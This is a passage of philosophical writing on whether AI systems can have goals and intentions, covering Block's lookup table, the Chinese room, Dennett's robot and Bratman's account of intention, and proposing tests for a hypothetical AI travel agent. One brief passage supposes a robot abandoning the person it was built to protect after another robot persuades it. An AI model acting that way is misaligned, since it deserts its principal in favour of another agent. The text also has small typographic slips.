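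Daniel Dennett proposed repairing the definition by adding that the system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block points out that this concedes his own case, because it sets a condition on the system's inner workings. He also doubts the condition is enough. A computer might avoid the explosion and still predict your every response by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. He thinks it would be calculating your thoughts without having any of its own, though he admits he doesn't fully argue for this.

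Hanoch Ben-Yami defends behaviourism differently in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering to him. But if the problem is that someone else composed the words, an observer who sees only the messages going in and out cannot detect it. "Behaviour" would then have to include where the words come from, which is much of what Block wanted.

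Block has a similar case, in which a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly on both boards, but none of the skill is his. Block distinguishes this borrowed skill from the abilities of an ordinary designed machine. If the lookup machine makes a pun, one of its programmers thought of it, but a machine with general problem-solving methods can produce answers that nobody put there. An identical lookup table that came about by cosmic accident would be no cleverer, though, so the main problem is how little the machine does.

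None of this requires a thinking system to work the way people do. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology were entirely different from ours. He excludes one kind of processing and doesn't claim to know what all intelligent processing has in common.

The argument about intelligence needs another step before it applies to goals. The travel table has an entry for what to do if a flight sells out, and another for what to do if the next flight sells out too. It is as persistent and plastic as any system could be, so in the modest sense it seems to have the goal of a trip within budget. But nothing in it plays the role of wanting such a trip. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the agent's built-in spending limit. If the agent compares fares with a limit, she can change one number and all its later choices adjust, but if it uses the table, she has to rewrite a vast number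 of entries, because no single part of the table keeps costs down. Block says in a note that his machine has no mental states.

### Whether a complete mechanism leaves room for purpose

Block's machine suggests that the wrong mechanism can rule out thought. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that any complete mechanism would rule out purpose. His example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto the roof. Suppose that scientists find laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", and that these laws cover every movement the man makes on the ladder. Malcolm's argument then runs:

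1. The man's neural states are sufficient for his movements.
2. So he would have moved in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat.
3. If an intention causes a movement, the movement would not have happened without it.
4. So his intention did not cause his movements.
5. Intentions are tied by their very meaning to effects on behaviour, so if they never had any effects, nobody would have intentions.

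The last step draws on Charles Taylor, who held that if nothing stops a man from doing X and he still does not do it, he cannot have intended to. This is part of what "intend" means, so no experiment could refute it. Taylor inferred that no deeper law could explain why action follows intention, because the connection does not depend on any fact that might have been otherwise. He also gave the example of a mechanical dog built to chase rabbits, discussed in Long's *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*. Someone can explain the dog's movements without mentioning purpose, so in Taylor's view it isn't really after the rabbits. The same reasoning would apply to a chess program, since its code determines every move.

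Malcolm also concluded that anyone who asserts that mechanism is true provides a counterexample to it, because asserting something is an intentional act. He accepted that this does not make mechanism false. In a postscript he admitted that he was not entirely convinced by his own position and had not proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other. Williamson, in *Mechanism and Rationality*, defends the incompatibility against several theories that deny it. Taylor, in *How is mechanism conceivable?* (online edition 2012), asks whether an account of behaviour in terms of the nervous system has to be mechanist at all.

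Step 2 is the weak point. Alvin Goldman agreed that a cause must normally be necessary for its effect, but denied that a sufficient neural state makes the intention unnecessary. As Long reports it, his reply appeals to possible laws linking a person's wants with neural states. If the man is in state q only when he wants his hat, then without the want he would not have been in q. He would have stayed on the ground unless something else had moved his legs. Similarly, the motion of air molecules is sufficient to make the mercury in a thermometer rise, but it doesn't follow that the mercury would have risen if the room had been cold. According to William Alston, Goldman also allowed one want and one belief to cause a whole sequence of ten steps, so he did not need a separate want for every rung.

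Malcolm objected to a similar view, on which a neural state causes both the intention and the climbing. He argued that if only a law of nature connects the intention to the climbing, the law might have been different, and people might always have climbed ladders when they intended not to. Malcolm rightly finds this absurd, but a functionalist can explain why it is. A state that regularly made people climb ladders would not play the role of an intention to stay off them, so it would not be that intention. Intentions tend to lead to action by definition, but finding out which brain state plays that role takes experiments. Similarly, poisons are harmful by definition, and chemists can still explain how arsenic does its harm. This also answers Taylor's point about deeper laws.

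It may be enough for Long's reply that this man's wanting his hat corresponds, on this occasion, to something in his nervous system. The reply doesn't depend on general laws linking wants with brain states. Long also thinks that intentions explain actions while neural events explain movements, so the two explanations don't compete. This is less persuasive if it means that intentions make no difference to movements, since the man's legs would have stayed still if he had not wanted the hat. But Long accepts that they would have, and the reply to Malcolm needs only that.

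Malcolm compared the brain to a hidden electric motor that opens a door just as someone turns the knob. The person did not open the door, so by analogy, perhaps someone whose neurons move his hand does not move it himself. Long replied that the motor excludes the person only because turning the knob has no connection with the motor. Tracing the nerves that run to a man's hand does not show that he is disconnected from it.

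Some discoveries about mechanism would show that a movement was not the person's doing. When someone touches a hot stove, her hand starts to jerk back before the signal reaches her brain, and Long thinks this gives her reason to withdraw the claim that she pulled it away. Long also imagines a man who is asked to raise his finger when a red light comes on. Without his knowledge, an experimenter has blocked the nerves to the finger and moves it by radio. The man wrongly believes that he raised it. In both cases the cause bypasses the processes that connect perception, memory and desire with action, whereas the neurons that moved the man up the ladder did not.

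Long goes further and argues that finding a complete mechanism in something supports the belief that it is an agent. The philosopher H. H. Price had imagined an oak whose rustling leaves formed intelligible words. If a botanist found wires leading to a hidden control panel, the intelligence would belong to whoever sat at the panel. If she found that the tree had its own organs for perceiving, remembering and controlling its leaves, she would have reason to credit the tree with the intelligence. We can investigate a software travel agent that keeps looking for a cheap flight in the same way. If logs showed that a clerk typed every search, the persistence would be the clerk's. If they showed that the searches came from the software's own handling of prices and budgets, we could rule out that explanation.

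Long does not conclude that the mechanical dog has purposes. Long's objection is that the dog is a device and not a subject of experience. This objection makes consciousness a requirement for having purposes, and that requirement needs a defence separate from Taylor's argument.

### Requiring a representation of the goal

To have goals, a system may need a particular kind of inner mechanism, not just one that is compatible with having them. Jerry Fodor held that to want something is to have an inner symbol that stands for it and helps cause one's behavior. Fred Dretske stressed that the symbol must have its effect because of what it stands for. He contrasted this with a soprano's singing, which may shatter a glass regardless of what the words mean.

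An AI travel agent might keep a file that reads "goal: a trip under $1,900". If the surrounding program never puts the file into the model's prompt, the file represents the goal but has no effect on what the agent does. If the file is so large that it crashes the program, it has an effect, but because of its size rather than its meaning. To satisfy Dretske's condition, the agent would have to reject a $2,100 itinerary because the file sets a limit of $1,900.

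Dennett offered a chess program as a counterexample to Fodor. A designer had said that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and useful for prediction, yet the program contained no explicit statement of that aim, because the habit came from rules about other things. Fodor could reply that a system may follow a rule without representing it, but must represent whatever it is thinking about. If the early queen moves are a by-product, the program also will not take extra steps to make them when its other rules favour something else, so bringing the queen out early would also fail the earlier behavioural tests for a goal.

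Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) describes a related dispute about reasons. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies and appreciates flowers of any sort, so either fact could be his reason. "Mentalists" hold that which fact is his reason depends on the content of the mental state he acts on, such as a belief that she likes lilies. "Teleologists" hold that it depends on how the action works. On Ruth Millikan's version, her liking lilies is his reason if such gifts have succeeded partly because the recipients liked lilies, and if he gives lilies now because of those successes. Both sides accept that beliefs help cause action, but teleologists explain what a belief is about by what the action needs to succeed.

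Butterfill thinks that each side is right about some actions. A man who sprints for the last bus acts purposefully without considering why running might help, and infants and rats act purposefully without reflecting on reasons at all. At other times, people act partly because they see their reasons as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider that directs its legs to reach another spot on a table but lacks the richer psychology behind much human action. A requirement that suits adults' deliberate actions may therefore be too strict for goals in general.

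Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, denies that inner states are the most basic explanation of action. When Boris returns a jacket because he cannot afford it, his finances explain this more basically than his thoughts about them do. Stout holds that purposeful activity comes from a process that adapts its results to whatever is in fact the rational thing to do, and that people attribute intentions based on such activity. False beliefs are an obvious difficulty for this view. If Boris is rich but has misread his bank statement, he still returns the jacket, and the explanation has to mention his mistake.

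The different requirements lead to different verdicts on the thermostat and the chess program. The last column of the table covers a lookup table that makes the same move as the program in every position.

| What having a goal requires | Thermostat | Chess program that searches | Lookup table with the same moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right behaviour across circumstances | Has one in a modest sense | Has one | Has one |
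| A state that plays the role of a desire | Barely: the setting works with one reading to produce one response | In part: the scoring works with information about the opponent's replies | Has none |
| Behaviour with no complete mechanical explanation | Has none | Has none | Has none |
| A representation of the goal that causes the behaviour | Has one if the setting represents a temperature | Has one if it represents checkmate or a high score | Has none, if it stores only moves |

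Malcolm and Charles Taylor would draw the conclusion in the third row about people too if neuroscience explained all human movements, so nobody can use that row to deny goals to machines alone. The thermostat does surprisingly well in the last row, but Dretske would have been stricter. He thought that a state's meaning helps explain a system's behaviour only if the system learned to use the state because of what it indicates. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and works the switch. The strip controls the switch because an engineer knew that it bends, not because the thermostat learned anything. A chess program with scoring rules written by a programmer fails Dretske's test for the same reason, but one that developed its scoring from thousands of wins and losses might pass.

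The representation requirement could also help settle whether a chess program's goal is checkmate or a high score. In a traditional program, someone can read the code and find the lines that test for checkmate, the number they add to the score and the instruction to choose the highest total. A program that learned to play from examples may have no such lines, so researchers have to experiment on its internal activity to find out whether anything in it represents checkmate.

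## Deciding whether goals require understanding or consciousness

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside a chess program that learned from examples, and the pattern appears whenever checkmate is close. They would probably say that the pattern represents checkmate. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a program only sorts symbols by their shapes, and that any meaning they have comes from the people who write or use the program. If he was right, the pattern represents checkmate only to the researchers, and the program cannot want to win because none of its states is about winning.

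Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The term covers much more than intentions, since a belief about Paris, a desire for a beer and a map of California all have this property.

### The Chinese room

Searle argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a customer in a story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though the story didn't say so.

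Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand, with stories in Chinese, which he cannot read:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. Someone passes in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by shape alone.
3. A third batch arrives, with more rules that specify which symbols to pass out in response.
4. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he passes out the answers. He knows none of this.

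John Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program to answer questabout stories in Chinese. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and people outside the room find both sets of answers equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the program does only what he does with the Chinese symbols, so he concludes that it understands nothing either.

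Block's lookup-table machine seems mindless because its processing is so crude. A more sophisticated program would avoid that objection but not the Chinese room objection, because the man in the room can follow any program. The Chinese room objection therefore applies to functional criteria as well as behavioural ones.

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also finds it absurd that the man and some "bits of paper" could together understand Chinese when the man alone does not. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett misquoted this phrase as "a few slips of paper". Dennett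 admitted the error in a letter to The New York Review of Books after Searle accused them of fabricating a quotation. The wording matters a little because the systems reply sounds less plausible if the system is small, and the rules for a real conversation in Chinese would fill a very large library.

The answer about memorising assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no part of him can. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's brain may weigh three pounds, for example, although he does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a case by David Cole that makes the man's own view harder to trust. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons would find it implausible that their combined activity produced an understanding of English, but Cole does understand English.

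Searle also objects that the systems reply would make his stomach a thinker, because someone could describe digestion as information processing. The objection is weaker than he suggests, because a functionalist can say that the stomach runs the wrong program, as nothing in it combines with other states to produce answers about hamburgers.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands none of the symbols. But the reply is about the robot, not the man inside it, so his failure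 to understand counts against the robot only if Searle has already answered the systems reply.

Searle argues that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand, just as we don't expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a computer that simulates an adding machine produces real sums, and a simulated travel agent can buy a real ticket. A simulation of something is therefore sometimes a real instance of it, and it is not obvious whether this holds for having a goal.

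Even if the Chinese room shows that programs do not understand, it does not by itself show that they have no goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an earlier version of the idea in the work of Alan Turing, who wrote about a "paper machine", a chess program in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. A clerk who has never heard of chess could follow it and pass out the moves without trying to checkmate anyone. But the moves would still defend the king against attack, and the paper machine would do as well as an electronic one on tests of persistence and plasticity. In the modest sense, something in that room has the goal of checkmate, although nobody in it understands chess. To rule this out, Searle would need the premise that a system has a goal only if it understands what the goal is, which would also rule out goals in bacteria that swim towards oxygen.

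### Original and derived aboutness

Searle would reply that the bacteria and the paper machine only behave as if they had goals. His *The Rediscovery of the Mind* explains the difference with three sentences about thirst. "I am thirsty" is literally true of someone who has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" is a harmless figure of speech, because the lawn is in a condition that would make a person thirsty. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" literally means "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls the person's thirst intrinsic, the lawn's thirst "as-if", and the French sentence's meaning derived. Other philosophers use "original" to mean roughly the same as his "intrinsic".

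He warns that anyone who gives up the distinction will have to say that everything is mental, and that a stone falls because it wants to reach the centre of the earth. He also quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with a "highly developed decision making ability", and asks whether anyone thinks it decides things as a brain does.

Unlike the gut, the stone is not a good example, because Dennett's test of predictive success already separates stones from agents without any need to ask whether they are conscious.

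Dennett rejects the idea that people have original intentionality. He begins with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Its makers' intentions determine what its accepting state means, so accepting a metal slug counts as a mistake. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was the same size and weight as a quarter. If the new owner picked the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its accepting state now means "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

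Most philosophers who believe in original intentionality would accept all this, because it's only a drinks machine. Dennett's next case is harder for them. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule until 2401. To keep the capsule safe, you build a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It may even abandon you if another robot persuades it to serve some other purpose. Dennett says that if the robot's plans have only derived meaning because you built it to protect you, then ours do too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes.

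Searle could reply that natural selection does not literally want or mean anything, so no meaning can derive from it. Dennett agrees that natural selection represents nothing, and admits that it is odd for literal meaning to depend on something metaphorical. He still thinks that when two interpretations of an organism's inner state fit its evolved function equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that, for the contents of thoughts, Dennett fails to establish any of the four conclusions he seems to want: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that the two kinds do not differ, and that the original kind does not exist.

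"Derived" can mean that something still depends on people for its meaning, or only that it originally came from them. The French sentence still depends on its users, and if everybody forgot French it would mean nothing. The robot's aims came from you, but it would go on looking for energy even if you died in the capsule and nobody remembered why you had built it. Its dependence on you is more like a grown man's dependence on the parents who taught him to save money. The travel agent built on a language model has some of both kinds of dependence. People gave "$1,900" its meaning, but once the figure is in the prompt, the agent can go on rejecting more expensive trips without anyone reading its messages. Where a goal came from therefore does not settle whether the system has it now. Searle would still say that the robot and the travel agent mean nothing by their symbols, but he would need the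 Chinese room argument to show it, because the history of how people built them is not enough.

### Whether mental states must be able to become conscious

Searle also ties intentionality to consciousness. He accepts that people have unconscious beliefs and desires. A man in a dreamless sleep, for instance, still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. But he holds that a state is mental only if it is the sort of thing that could become conscious, a claim he calls the connection principle. His argument is roughly this:

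1. Unconscious beliefs and desires are literally mental, not as-if.
2. Every belief or desire presents its object under some aspect and not others. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same thing.
3. Behaviour cannot fix the aspect, since anyone who seeks water is also seeking H₂O. A description of his neurons does not fix it either.
4. While a desire is unconscious, there is nothing to it except the condition of his neurons.
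5. So the desire can have its aspect only because those neurons are able to cause a conscious thought that has it.

A desire still counts as mental even if repression or brain damage stops it from becoming a conscious thought. The fatty sheaths around nerve fibres help make thinking possible, but they don't count as mental because they could never become a thought.

Step 3 is the most questionable. A state's aspect might depend on how it combines with other states, even though no experiment can give a man water without H₂O. For example, a man who wants water but knows no chemistry will leave a bottle alone if a sign says it contains H₂O. Searle answers that even the man's replies to "do you want water?" and "do you want H₂O?" leave open what he means by the words. This is correct about each word taken alone, but it is less clear that his meaning would still be open given everything he would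 say, infer and do, together with the inner states that produce it.

Block objected to the idea of accessibility to consciousness "in principle". Many English speakers pronounce the "ng" in "finger" and "singer" differently. If someone tells them that "to bling" is to look under tables, they pronounce "blinger" like "singer", so they seem to follow a rule, though none of them can bring it to mind. Searle says people can have a desire for water that a blockage keeps from consciousness, because the same brain state is conscious in others. Block imagines a species that is conscious of using the rule and is in the same brain state as we are when we use it. By Searle's reasoning, the rule is accessible in us too, and we have a blockage. If this counts as being accessible in principle, the connection principle excludes very little.

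Under this principle, whether a machine can have goals depends on whether it can be conscious. If the travel agent can't be conscious, then none of its states is a desire for a cheap trip, however well that state guides its searches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding and does not directly support his later conclusions about consciousness. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness might hold that a program can understand without being conscious, or that a robot could have a dog's consciousness, beliefs and desires without understanding any language.

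### What Taylor's list leaves out

Richard Taylor lists things that people do and rocks do not, but he leaves out being in pain and tasting coffee. One item on his list, repenting, probably involves feeling bad, but we need not mention any sensation to describe how a tenant compares two flats and takes the cheaper one. So the constitutive claim could be right about goals without explaining anything about feeling. It would be wrong if it meant that the activities on the list are all there is to a mind.

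Many people think that a system must have feelings to have goals, because nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". When a cheap flight sells out, a traveller who hoped to book it is disappointed, but flight-booking software just runs another search. If wanting something includes being pleased to get it or sorry to miss it, the software doesn't want anything.

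The usual reply is that wanting and feeling can occur without each other. A woman may want her grandchildren to plant an oak after her death, though she will feel nothing when they do. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use for signalling. The rats made no effort to eat and would have starved without help, but they still showed facial signs of pleasure when sugar touched their tongues. This suggests that different brain processes produce wanting and liking.

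Both examples show that a particular desire need not come with a particular feeling, but they don't settle whether a creature that had never felt anything could have desires. The woman has had a lifetime of feelings, and she may care about the oak because of them. The rats lost their wanting and kept what looks like pleasure, whereas an unfeeling agent would have to want things without feeling pleasure. Whether such an agent could have desires depends partly on what "matter" means, since the sold-out flight does matter to the software in the sense that it affects what the software does next.

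### Goals that people do not know they have

Psychologists have tried to show experimentally that people can pursue a goal without being aware of it. John Bargh and colleagues (2001), in *The Automated Will*, gave students a word-search puzzle that contained either words about achievement, such as "strive" and "succeed", or neutral words. Students who had seen the achievement words did better on the puzzles that followed. In another experiment, students made words out of letter tiles until a voice on an intercom told them to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57% of those who had seen the achievement words carried on, compared with 22% of the others. They seem to have been pursuing a goal that the puzzle had given them without their knowledge.

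Later studies have cast doubt on these results. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) repeated the puzzle experiment twice, once with 98 people and once with 66, and found no effect either time. They did not repeat the intercom experiment. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) tested a related claim, that words about old age make people walk more slowly. They found no such effect when they timed people automatically. In a second experiment, the effect appeared only when the experimenters expected it.

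Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) pooled 133 studies in which words seen in passing were meant to influence behaviour. The average effect was about 0.35 standard deviations, which means the average person who saw the words would show more of the intended behaviour than about 64% of those who did not. They concluded that selective publication had inflated this effect only slightly. But researchers with no stake in the original result keep finding no effect in direct replications, so it is hard to be sure of that conclusion, and it seems best to treat the effect as unproven.

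Even a reliable effect would not show that a system without consciousness can have goals. The students were awake, knew they were doing puzzles, and could presumably have said they wanted to do well if asked. Their goal was the kind of unconscious state that Searle allows. Searle similarly thinks that a driver who arrives at work and remembers nothing of the trip was dimly conscious of the road the whole time, or he would have crashed.

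### Agency without consciousness

List proposes three conditions for free will in an AI system, and consciousness is not among them. The system must be an intentional agent, acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. He thinks we should decide whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we need them to explain its behaviour well, as we do with people. He does not claim that any current system meets them, but he cites Frank Martela, who argued in 2025 that some agents built on language models already have "functional free will".

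List illustrates his conditions with the way judges treat a premeditated crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. The example is awkward for someone who wants to leave consciousness out, because the most natural reason to excuse a sleepwalker, who may steer round a chair and open the refrigerator, is that he was not properly conscious. List would presumably say that the sleepwalker could not weigh reasons or control himself in the normal way. In people, these abilities and consciousness usually fail together, so it is difficult to tell which matters. A machine that weighed reasons well but was never conscious would separate them, but people who disagree about sleepwalkers would probably disagree about the machine too.

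Some philosophers think that what AI systems lack is life. Searle held that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, as dependent on its chemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. He thought that Martians made of different stuff might also have it, and so might an artificial machine if it had the same "causal powers" as a brain. But he never specified which powers these are, so we can't use his view to tell whether a new machine has intentionality.

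The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised the account of purpose that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave in 1943. He argued that what an organism does has a point for the organism itself, because it must keep feeding and rebuilding itself to stay in existence, whereas a torpedo exists whether or not it is running. List mentions a related argument from 2017, in which Farnsworth held that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes" (roughly, things whose parts exist for the sake of the whole and by means of it). On views like these, a bacterium has purposes and the travel agent has none, though presumably neither feels anything.

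This is a plausible account of having a goal of one's own, since nobody assigned the bacterium its need for oxygen. It works less well for goals in general. A hunger striker pursues a goal that may kill him. Dennett's robot, on the other hand, finds its own energy and avoids danger. A defender of the biological view can reply that the robot did not grow itself and doesn't continually rebuild its parts. That difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should decide whether the robot is trying to reach a source of fuel.

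In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth made a related argument that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the current path, though more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Someone could accept this and still hold that AI agents have goals.

These views have different implications for how people should treat AI systems. List connects free will with responsibility, so a system that met his conditions could be a candidate for praise or blame. Meeting them would not show that the system can be harmed. *AI Wellbeing* argues that some existing systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them, even if they are not conscious. According to one theory it considers, people's lives go better when they get what they want, whether or not they feel satisfied. If language agents have desires, getting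 what they want would be good for them on this theory. The paper claims only that there is a significant probability that some AI systems have wellbeing or soon will. On the desire theory, that probability can be no higher than the probability that they have desires.

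## Testing for intentions and plans

The travel agent may want a cheap trip without intending to book one. A traveller may want to spend the same weekend in both Dallas and Denver, but once she intends to go to Dallas, she stops looking at flights to Denver and starts wondering where to stay. Her intention settles, at least for now, what she will do about her goal. A system that shows persistence and plasticity, which are evidence of a goal, may therefore still have no intentions.

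People talk about intention in three ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention illustrates them with a writer who intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, types with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, and types those words intentionally. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson started from actions already under way, while Michael Bratman started from plans for the future. Conradie (2014) considers their theories of intention the three most influential, and each suggests something to test.

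### Asking why

Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, describes Anscombe's book *Intention* as primarily an account of doing something on purpose. Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", meant as a request for the person's reason, applies to it. In one example, a man is moving a handle up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is filling the cistern of a house. Asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants the people inside dead. Michael Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe, points out that the man's planning would have run in the opposite order, from the deaths back to the handle. The question still applies if the answer is "no particular reason", as it might be for someone doodling. It does not apply if the answer is "I didn't know I was doing that", as the man might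 say if he were making the pump squeak out a tune.

An action can therefore be intentional under one description but not another. "It booked the 7 a.m. flight" and "it booked the last seat on the plane" may describe the same event, and a judge has to say which she thinks the agent intended.

Asking the travel agent why it made a booking is a poor test of intention, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any booking, including one that a clerk made. But Anscombe did not think that having an intention requires being able to answer. She thought that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it cannot express it.

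In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what goes into the basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket, whereas the detective changes his list. A judge can use the same test on the file in which the travel agent keeps its itinerary. If the file lists a Friday flight but the airline's system shows a booking for Saturday, the agent could rebook the flight or change the file. The file is working as a plan if the agent rebooks, and as a record if the agent changes the file to match the booking, even if the developers named it "plan".

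### Davidson's climber

In 1963 Davidson argued that someone acts for a reason when a desire, in a broad sense, and a belief about the action together cause them to act. For example, a woman opens the window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. Davidson insisted that the reason must cause the action because people often have reasons they don't act on. A man who leaves a party may be tired and also want to avoid his former wife, who has just arrived, but leave for only one of these reasons.

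This deals with the man who tripped on the stairs with the breakfast tray, because neither his desire nor his belief made him drop it, but it doesn't deal with a case Davidson raised ten years later. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Davidson concluded that the desire and belief must cause the action in the right way for the action to be intentional, and he despaired of saying what that way is.

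Software can go wrong like this too. Suppose the travel agent has reserved an expensive hotel and spends so long working out whether to cancel that its session expires and the reservation lapses. Its concern with the budget caused the reservation to lapse, but it never decided to cancel. An observer can often tell an intended result from an unintended one by obstructing it. If the rope had caught on the climber's glove, his shaking hands would not have freed it, but a man who meant to drop his companion would have tugged at it.

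Davidson's early account also left out intentions for the future. By 1978 he had accepted that someone can intend to do something before taking any step towards it, and Bratman built his theory around such intentions.

### What a commitment does

Bratman asked why people decide things in advance rather than at the last moment. He answered that they have little time to think and need to coordinate, both with one another and with their own later actions. A traveller who decides on Monday to fly on Friday can book a hotel on Tuesday without going over the flights again.

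*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) adopts three roles that Bratman gave to intentions: they lead an agent to look for means, reject options that conflict with them and check its progress. Bratman also held that a settled intention resists reconsideration, though not in all circumstances.

These roles suggest four tests for the travel agent:

1. Secure the outcome another way. If the user says that her company has already booked the trip, an agent that was searching in order to get her one should stop.
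2. Make the chosen means fail. If the flight sells out, the agent should try another airline or another day. Sending the same request again is weaker evidence, since the program around the model may do that automatically.
3. Offer something attractive that conflicts with the plan, such as a free museum ticket for Sunday when the flight home is on Saturday.
4. After the agent has settled on an option, make another one slightly better.

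Testing the last of these takes a comparison, because an agent that reconsiders everything at every step will also stay with Friday for as long as Friday is best. Suppose the agent has settled on Friday but bought nothing, and the Thursday fare then drops to $5 below the Friday fare. The judge can give the same request and fares to fresh copies of the agent that have no record of the earlier choice. If 80% of the fresh copies pick Thursday, but only 10% of the copies that had settled on Friday switch to it, the earlier choice is making the difference. The judge should then make Thursday $500 cheaper. An agent that still won't switch may just be repeating what it wrote before.

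Testing late in a long session is also useful, because an agent's earlier choices could gradually lose influence. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes systems that keep no record of a user's intent after one turn, systems in which that intent gradually loses influence, and systems that keep to it until someone revises or revokes it. Inactivity is weak evidence against an intention, because a standing intention can lie dormant (Ferreira, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, 2026). An agent that has decided to book when fares fall may do nothing for a week.

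The thermostat passes the first test, because it switches its heater off if someone warms the room with an electric fire. But it has no other means to try when the heater breaks, and no options to rule out. A traditional chess program has a goal and compares many ways of reaching it, but it searches again at every move and will switch to another line that scores a hundredth of a pawn better. Many programs store the best line from the last search, but only to make the next search faster. So a system can pursue a goal well without any commitment that lasts from one move to the next.

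Plans need a separate test, because an agent can print a list of steps without adopting it. One test is to change a later step and see what happens to the earlier ones. Suppose the travel agent's plan includes a dinner in Dallas at eight, and the agent has been rejecting flights that land after six. If the user cancels the dinner, the agent should stop rejecting those flights. If it still rejects them and has no other reason to, it was not choosing flights for the sake of the dinner.

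### The two bombers

Bratman used two examples to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. Terror Bomber plans to weaken the enemy by killing the children in a school. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy the munitions factory next door, and knows that the explosion will kill the same children. They drop the same bombs and expect the same deaths, but Bratman holds that only Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

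The difference appears in the rest of their planning. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full. Suppose both also consider a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, but Strategic Bomber doesn't have that reason to reject it. If the children survive the raid, Terror Bomber has to try again, while Strategic Bomber is finished as long as the factory is destroyed.

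Strategic Bomber doesn't intend the deaths he knows his bombs will cause, but that doesn't excuse him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping for the money after he discovers that the water is poisoned. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he doesn't intend to harm them. Lawyers similarly distinguish direct intent from indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. Showing that an AI system did not intend some harm therefore doesn't show that the harm was an accident.

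The travel agent's side effects are milder. If it books a flight with a six-hour wait in Denver, the wait may be only a consequence of choosing the low fare. A judge can test this by offering it an equally cheap direct flight and seeing whether it switches.

### Persistent goals and agents built to have intentions

Cohen and Levesque defined intention as a kind of persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, has chosen to make *p* true later, and won't give up this goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. A more flexible version also lets the agent give up the goal when its reason for wanting *p* no longer holds. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing it while believing that it is doing it. The belief requirement excludes cases where someone does what they intended by accident.

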